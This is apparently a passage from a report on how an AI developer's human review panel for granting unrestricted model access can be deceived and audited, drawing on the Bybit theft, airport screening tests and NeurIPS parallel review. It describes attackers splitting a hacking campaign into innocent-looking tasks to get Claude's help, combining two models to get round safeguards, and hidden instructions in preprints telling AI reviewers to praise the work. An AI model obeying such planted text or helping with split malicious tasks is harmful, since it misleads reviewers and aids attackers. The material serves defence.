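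The attackers, whom the FBI linked to North Korea, got the signers' approval without bribing or impersonating any of them. They broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, the company that made the wallet software, and altered the web page on which Bybit's staff approved transactions. The page worked normally until Bybit wanted to move money out of the wallet. The signers then saw what looked like a routine transfer between the exchange's own accounts, but their signatures gave the attackers control of the wallet.

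All the signers trusted the same false display, so requiring more signatures would probably not have helped. A perfect forgery causes the same kind of shared error on a review panel.

The signers had a second source of information, because each signature also went through a separate hardware device. In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, an analyst who investigated the theft says the signers approved the transaction without checking its full details on the device. However, Rivas and colleagues point out that the underlying data were hard for people to read. Bybit had also made a similar-looking transaction in January. Rivas and colleagues suggest that a simpler wallet, able to make only the kinds of transfer Bybit needed, could have shown the signers a readable message.

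Barda, Ziakin and Vanunu (2025) conclude in *The Bybit Incident* that companies must validate each transaction through several independent channels. For a review panel, this means checking the access a requester will actually receive. The virologist's reviewers may approve six months of access on one named account, while an altered approval page sends the system an order for permanent access on someone else's account.

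The second person who confirms a change should read it on a separate device that doesn't rely on the approval page, in case the page misstates the change. The device should show the account, the kind of help and the end date in plain words. If it showed a string of code, people would learn to click past it, and the check would be almost worthless. The one-day wait before access begins leaves time for the check. At five minutes each, checking about 450 grants would take about 38 hours a year.

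### Requests split into harmless parts

A requester can also mislead the panel by showing it only part of her plan. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The hackers broke the work into small tasks that looked innocent on their own, and told Claude it was running defensive tests for a legitimate security firm. The same method could work on a human panel.

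Suppose a malicious requester divides a project into five requests that each look as legitimate as an honest one. A 4-of-5 panel grants 92% of honest requests, so she has about a 65% chance of getting all five, compared with 0.046% if she asked for everything openly. In practice her chance may be higher, because harmless-looking requests might never reach the panel.

The defence against splitting a request is to link related requests and judge them together. American banks must similarly add up a customer's cash transactions over a day and report totals of more than $10,000. Splitting a deposit within the day therefore doesn't avoid the report, and it is a crime to split one for that purpose.

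A panel's task is harder because reviewers can't simply add up the parts of a dangerous project as they could sums of money. The request file should list everything the requester already has access to, and the reviewers should ask what she could do with all of it combined. Software can look for links between applicants, such as a shared payment card, address or project description.

Such software has to be very accurate because the developer's 10,000 yearly requests form about 50 million pairs. If it wrongly linked one pair in a million, staff would have about 50 false links to investigate each year, which would take them 50 hours. If it wrongly linked one pair in 10,000, they would have about 5,000 false links. Members of the same laboratory would also look suspicious because they work together, so a link should lead to questions rather than a refusal.

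Linking is also of limited use if the requester goes to several companies. In 2024 Erik Jones and colleagues showed that someone could complete a harmful task by combining two AI models, even if neither would do all of it alone. A capable model with safeguards handled the difficult but harmless-looking parts, and a weaker model without safeguards did the rest. Developers could share information about suspicious applicants, but honest applicants would lose some privacy, and one company's mistake could shut them out everywhere.

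### Persuasive applications written by AI

A well-written project plan used to be some evidence that the applicant understood the work, but it is now very weak evidence because an AI model can write one in minutes. Models can also be more persuasive than people. In a 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, people answered quiz questions for money while a partner tried to influence their answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken, was more successful than human partners who were paid to persuade, both when steering people towards right answers and when steering them towards wrong ones.

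In December 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. Training models to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructing them how to argue increased it by up to 27%. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with facts and figures. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

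Neither group of researchers tested trained reviewers who could check documents, and such reviewers may be harder to persuade. But even a modest effect would matter. If a persuasive application doubled each reviewer's chance of approving a malicious request from 10% to 20%, a 4-of-5 panel would grant about 15 times as many such requests.

The developer could leave requesters less room to persuade reviewers by limiting the project plan to a few pages with set questions, and by having staff pass on any queries so that the requester never talks directly to the reviewers. Staff should also verify the claims that would change the decision, because when a model overwhelms readers with facts, some of them may well be wrong. An honest requester with an unusual project may struggle to explain it in a short form, however. Trying to detect AI-written text would be a poor defence, because honest scientists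 use AI to write too, especially if English isn't their first language.

An application may also contain text intended only for an AI system. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 academic preprints with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise the work. Some of the instructions were in white or tiny type. Before using a model to summarise request files, the developer should convert each document to plain text and have a person compare that text with the visible pages. If that person finds instructions to the model, they should add them to the request file as evidence about the requester.

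## Testing whether the review works

Suppose the developer has run its panel for a year, received 10 malicious requests, and knows of nobody who misused the access it granted. This is weak evidence that the panel works, because there were few malicious requests and misuse may never be discovered or traced back to the developer. If the developer has a 5% chance of finding out about each wrongful grant, a panel that approved everything would still have a clean record 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A perfect panel would always have a clean record, so a clean year raises the odds that the panel is perfect, rather than one that approves everything, by a factor of only about 1.7.

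The developer can learn much more by testing the panel with fabricated requests, having two panels judge the same case, and auditing whether staff follow the procedure at all.

### What airports learned from false threats

A *seeded test case* is a fabricated request placed among real ones to see whether reviewers catch it. Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, which makes one easy to miss, so many airports have long used a similar test called threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag.

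Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) that inserting false threats into X-ray images of baggage makes threats more common, gives screeners feedback and measures how many threats each screener catches. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score too low to retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Screeners at the airport in the study caught 88% of the false threats.

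The test is useful only if the false threats look real, because a screener who learns to spot the fakes could get a high score and still miss a real weapon. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images. After adjusting for how they picked the sample, they found that 34% showed a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the software added the weapon to loose items in a tray, but 8% when it added the weapon to a bag.

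The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) also sends undercover testers through checkpoints with hidden threats. GAO's 2016 report *Aviation Security* says that screeners did worse when an outside contractor repeated tests that local staff had been running at 40 airports. TSA officials suspected that local staff had trouble keeping their own tests secret.

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) gives two likely reasons. At one airport, the official in charge of the tests stood at the checkpoint during them. At another, a screener said that staff often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag.

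Tests can also stop without anyone at headquarters noticing. In 2013 nearly 14% of US airports reported no results from threat image projection. TSA said staff had switched the software off because it didn't work on new X-ray machines.

Even a good test achieves little if nobody acts on the result. Starting in 2015, one TSA office reported nine weaknesses its undercover tests had found, but by September 2018 the agency had formally resolved none of them. In some cases, the agency took up to seven months just to decide which office should handle the problem.

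### Sending fabricated requests to a panel

The outside auditor should write the seeded cases, or hire people to write them, and keep the only list of which cases are seeded. Reviewers should know that such cases exist but not how many to expect. The auditor should use each invented applicant and employer only once, because reviewers will talk about the ones they have seen.

The auditor should submit some seeded cases through the ordinary application form to test the sorting and the identity checks. If those checks work, the panel will never see these cases, so the auditor should also place others directly in the panel's queue, each with a request file that looks as though staff have already verified it. If the panel approves one, the auditor can cancel the approval during the one-day wait before the account opens.

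The seeded cases can all be malicious. A reviewer could pass every test by refusing everything, but 98% of the real requests are honest, so her low approval rate would make this obvious.

Adding 60 seeded cases a year would raise the malicious share of the panel's caseload from 2% to 12.5%. This could make reviewers too suspicious, so the developer should watch for a rise in refusals of real requests. The tests would take 600 hours a year. If the panel can decide 12 cases a week, they would also lengthen the average time to a decision from three days to nearly six, causing about 7.5 units of harm. If the same panel also heard 50 appeals a year, the average would rise to nearly four weeks, so the developer would need more reviewers.

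### How many clean tests are enough?

If the panel wrongly grants a share m of malicious requests, its chance of handling n seeded malicious requests without a mistake is (1 − m)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when m is about 3/n, so after n such requests without a mistake, the developer can be 95% confident that m is below about 3/n.

Sixty cases without a miss show only that the miss rate is below 5%. The panel with a 2% shared error, which does more harm than refusing everyone, would still produce that result 29% of the time.

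The panel stops being better than refusing everyone at a miss rate of roughly 0.85%. To show that the panel's miss rate is below that, the developer would need about 350 test cases with no misses. These would take 3,500 hours and equal 70% of the panel's real yearly caseload. At 60 cases a year, the test would last almost six years, and by then both the reviewers and the forgeries would have changed.

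A good panel could also fail such a test. If staff expose nine in ten of the best forgeries, the panel wrongly grants about 0.25% of malicious requests, so it has only a 42% chance of getting through 350 cases without a mistake. If the panel made one mistake, the developer would need about 560 cases in total to reach the same conclusion.

The developer can learn more from 60 cases by looking at the reviewers' first votes. If the same five people judge all 60, a reviewer who approves 10% of malicious requests will wrongly approve about six, and one who approves 30% about 18. The votes can also show whether reviewers share a source of error. If each reviewer has a 10% error rate and their errors are independent, three or more of the five will wrongly approve the same case only about once every two years. Three such cases in one year would strongly suggest a shared source of error, even if the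 panel had refused every seeded case.

Testing one stage at a time also takes less work. Suppose the auditor sends 60 forgeries to the staff who verify facts, and they expose 54. The developer can then be 95% confident that they would expose at least 80% of such forgeries, well above the 60% needed for the panel to do better than refusing everyone. At an hour per forgery, this takes 60 hours instead of 3,500. But it assumes that 2% of malicious requests contain a forgery good enough to deceive every reviewer, and the developer can't learn from seeded cases how often real attackers manage that.

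### Attacks that nobody thought to test

The 3/n rule applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. If one malicious request in ten used a method the auditor never imagined, and the panel approved half of those, it would approve at least 5% of malicious requests, even if it had rejected all 1,000 seeded cases in the test.

GAO criticised one of TSA's two testing offices for choosing its scenarios largely by professional judgement, which gave little assurance that it was testing the most likely threats. The other office used the agency's risk assessment, which is a better method but is limited to threats that someone has already recognised. Bybit's signers might have refused suspicious-looking transfers in a test and still approved the real theft, because the attackers had changed what the signers saw.

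The developer can reduce this problem by hiring different outsiders each year and giving them a goal, such as obtaining access under a false name, instead of a script. It could pay them more if they succeed. It can also base some cases on attacks against other organisations. The outsiders' reports should stay sealed because a real impostor could use an account of a successful method. Even with these measures, the developer can't show that the outsiders have thought of everything.

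### When two panels judge the same case

In *parallel review*, two panels judge the same request without knowing about each other, which shows how much the decision depends on who makes it. The best-known examples come from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports both results.

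| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected if committees chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

About half of the accepted papers would therefore have been different if the conference had repeated its review. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that the 2014 result surprised some researchers, although guesses made before the experiment had been roughly right.

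A unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it looks. In 2021 the committees didn't know that anyone else was judging the same papers, and on 24 papers the two committees unanimously reached opposite decisions. Similarly, one ethics board unanimously approved GAO's invented medical device and another unanimously rejected it.

The committees could also flag papers for ethical concerns. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. This disagreement is worrying for a developer that relies on its staff's judgement to decide which requests need a panel.

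The 23% figure doesn't predict how often review panels would disagree. A conference accepts about a quarter of its submissions, and many papers could reasonably go either way, while the panel in the example approves about 90% of requests. Two such panels working as intended would disagree on about 15% of requests, and two that approved 90% at random would disagree on 18%. If 50 cases were judged twice, the developer would expect seven or eight disagreements from the working panels and nine from the random ones, which is too small a difference to tell them apart.

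Refusals are more informative than approvals. If the panels work as intended, a second panel will also refuse about 27% of the requests the first panel refused, compared with 10% if both decide at random. The developer should therefore choose most of its parallel cases from the refusals, but include some approvals so that the second panel can't guess the earlier decision.

Parallel review can reveal specific oversights, but it can't find an error that both panels share. In 2021 the conference organisers rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what they considered a fatal flaw.

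Otherwise NeurIPS accepted any paper that either committee had recommended. A developer shouldn't copy this rule, since an impostor would then need to persuade only one of two panels. It could instead combine the panels' ten votes and require seven approvals, as it does for appeals.

### Does anyone follow the rule?

Seeded cases and parallel review test how well people judge the requests they see, but they don't show whether someone is opening accounts without asking the panel. The developer needs a compliance audit to check that, by comparing what staff are supposed to do with what they actually do.

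In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked secret files about the agency's surveillance programmes. According to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018), the agency's director responded with a two-person rule for access to sensitive information. The rule was one of 40 measures against dishonest insiders. In June 2015 the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34 of them.

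The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) reports on an audit of seven of the 40 measures at four sites. The auditors chose measures they thought especially important for security. They found that the NSA had carried out two effectively and two partially, but had not effectively carried out the other three.

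The two-person rule for data centres and machine rooms was one of the two partial successes. The auditors saw unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment inside the rooms at three of the four sites. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) describes the published report as heavily redacted, so outsiders can't see everything that was missing.

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General also found that the NSA had reported some measures as complete when they were only partly complete. One measure was meant to reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable devices. The NSA had lost its original list of these people, so it estimated how many there had been. It then made everyone reapply, received fewer requests than its estimate and recorded the measure as complete. Over the next 12 months, the number of people with permission rose steadily.

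The NSA replied that it had acted urgently after the leak, and called its progress in a short time "a good news story". The auditors agreed that the agency had reduced some of the risk. But the NSA's own Office of the Inspector General said in its report for April to September 2018 that two-person controls were still "not properly implemented" for data centres and equipment rooms. At the end of that period, 506 of the office's 835 open recommendations were overdue, 183 by more than a year. Defense One (2019) reported the same weakness in the two-person controls the following July.

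A developer's auditor should check the controls directly instead of accepting a report that they exist. From the system that controls the accounts, she should get a list of everyone with unrestricted access and compare it with the panel's decisions. Each account should match a decision that was made before the account opened and had at least four approvals, and it should have the limits the panel set. Software could do most of this in minutes for about 450 grants a year.

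Compliance with other rules can be checked only by watching people work. Researchers observed the nurses in Sydney instead of counting signatures, and found that the nurses almost never did the independent checks their hospital required. The auditor could sit in on panel meetings to see whether reviewers discuss cases before they vote.

The 3/n rule helps her decide how many records to examine. If staff broke a rule in 5% of cases, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those cases.

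### What to measure all year round

Between tests, the developer can track figures already in its records. The table gives rough values for the running example and what a change in each might indicate.

| Measure | Value in the example | What a change might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate of each reviewer | 88% | A rise may mean habit, pressure or bribery. A fall may mean fear of blame |
| Disagreement in the first votes | 41% of cases | A fall may mean that reviewers talk before voting or have stopped reading. A rise may mean that the criteria are unclear |
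| Time spent before discussion | At least 75 minutes | A fall may mean that reviewers have too many cases |
| Appeals upheld | About 35 of 50, if everyone refused appeals | A rise in refusals that appeals reverse may mean that the panel is too strict. A rate near zero may mean that the appeal reviewers defer to it |
| Overrides by executives | Few or none | A rise may mean that customers have found a way round the panel |
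| Emergency grants | Depends on events | A rise may mean that people are abusing the emergency route or that the ordinary one is too slow |

As with the refusal count, a change in any of these figures is only a reason to read some of the cases.

Chance alone will also produce differences between reviewers' approval rates. If each of 15 reviewers judges 167 randomly assigned cases a year and they are all equally strict, about 95% of their approval rates will fall between 83% and 93%. An approval rate of 98% therefore deserves a closer look, while 91% doesn't. Even with no real differences in strictness, at least one of the 15 will fall outside the range in about half of all years.

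The developer shouldn't pay or promote reviewers according to these figures, because a reviewer who knows that her manager wants disagreement in 41% of cases can easily disagree that often.

### What a 99% approval rate means

An approval rate means little unless the developer knows which requests it covers. In the running example, the panel approves about 450 of the 500 requests it reviews, or 90%. If the developer also approves all 9,500 requests that skip the panel, its overall approval rate is 99.5%. This could be a sign of good sorting, because nearly all the requests are legitimate and the panel reviews the few that might not be.

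A 99% approval rate would be alarming for the panel alone. The panel would be approving 495 of 500 requests when only 490 are honest, so at least five approvals would be wrong.

Outsiders usually don't know how many requests deserve refusal, so they can interpret the same approval rate in opposite ways. Lawfare notes that the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves more than 99% of the government's applications, and critics have called it a rubber stamp. In the court's *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* (2013), the presiding judge replied that the figure leaves out applications that the government changes or withdraws after learning that a judge would probably refuse them. From July to September 2013, 24.4% of matters ended with substantive changes because of the court's questions or actions. Judge James Boasberg later put the share at about 20%, according to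 Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies*.

These changes are good evidence that somebody reads the applications. But KBIA (2013) points out that the court's staff may meet government lawyers two or three times a week, which could also suggest that the relationship is too close. Careful reading also doesn't expose unsupported facts, since 29 applications were approved even though their Woods Files were missing or faulty.

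The ethics board that approved GAO's invented device had a similar approval rate. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human research subjects protection* identifies the board as Coast IRB, a company that advertised decisions within 48 hours, and says it approved all 356 proposals it received in five years. Figures presented at a congressional hearing show one rejection. Either way, the rate was above 99%, but that alone doesn't show whether Coast received unusually good proposals or approved almost anything. GAO's fabricated proposal gave much better evidence, because the investigators knew the board should have refused it.

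A developer should publish the panel's approval rate separately from the rate for all requests, along with the number of requests that people changed or withdrew during review. It should also report how many seeded cases the panel received and how many it approved. A panel that approves requests automatically would approve all 60 seeded cases in a year, while one that works as intended would probably approve none.
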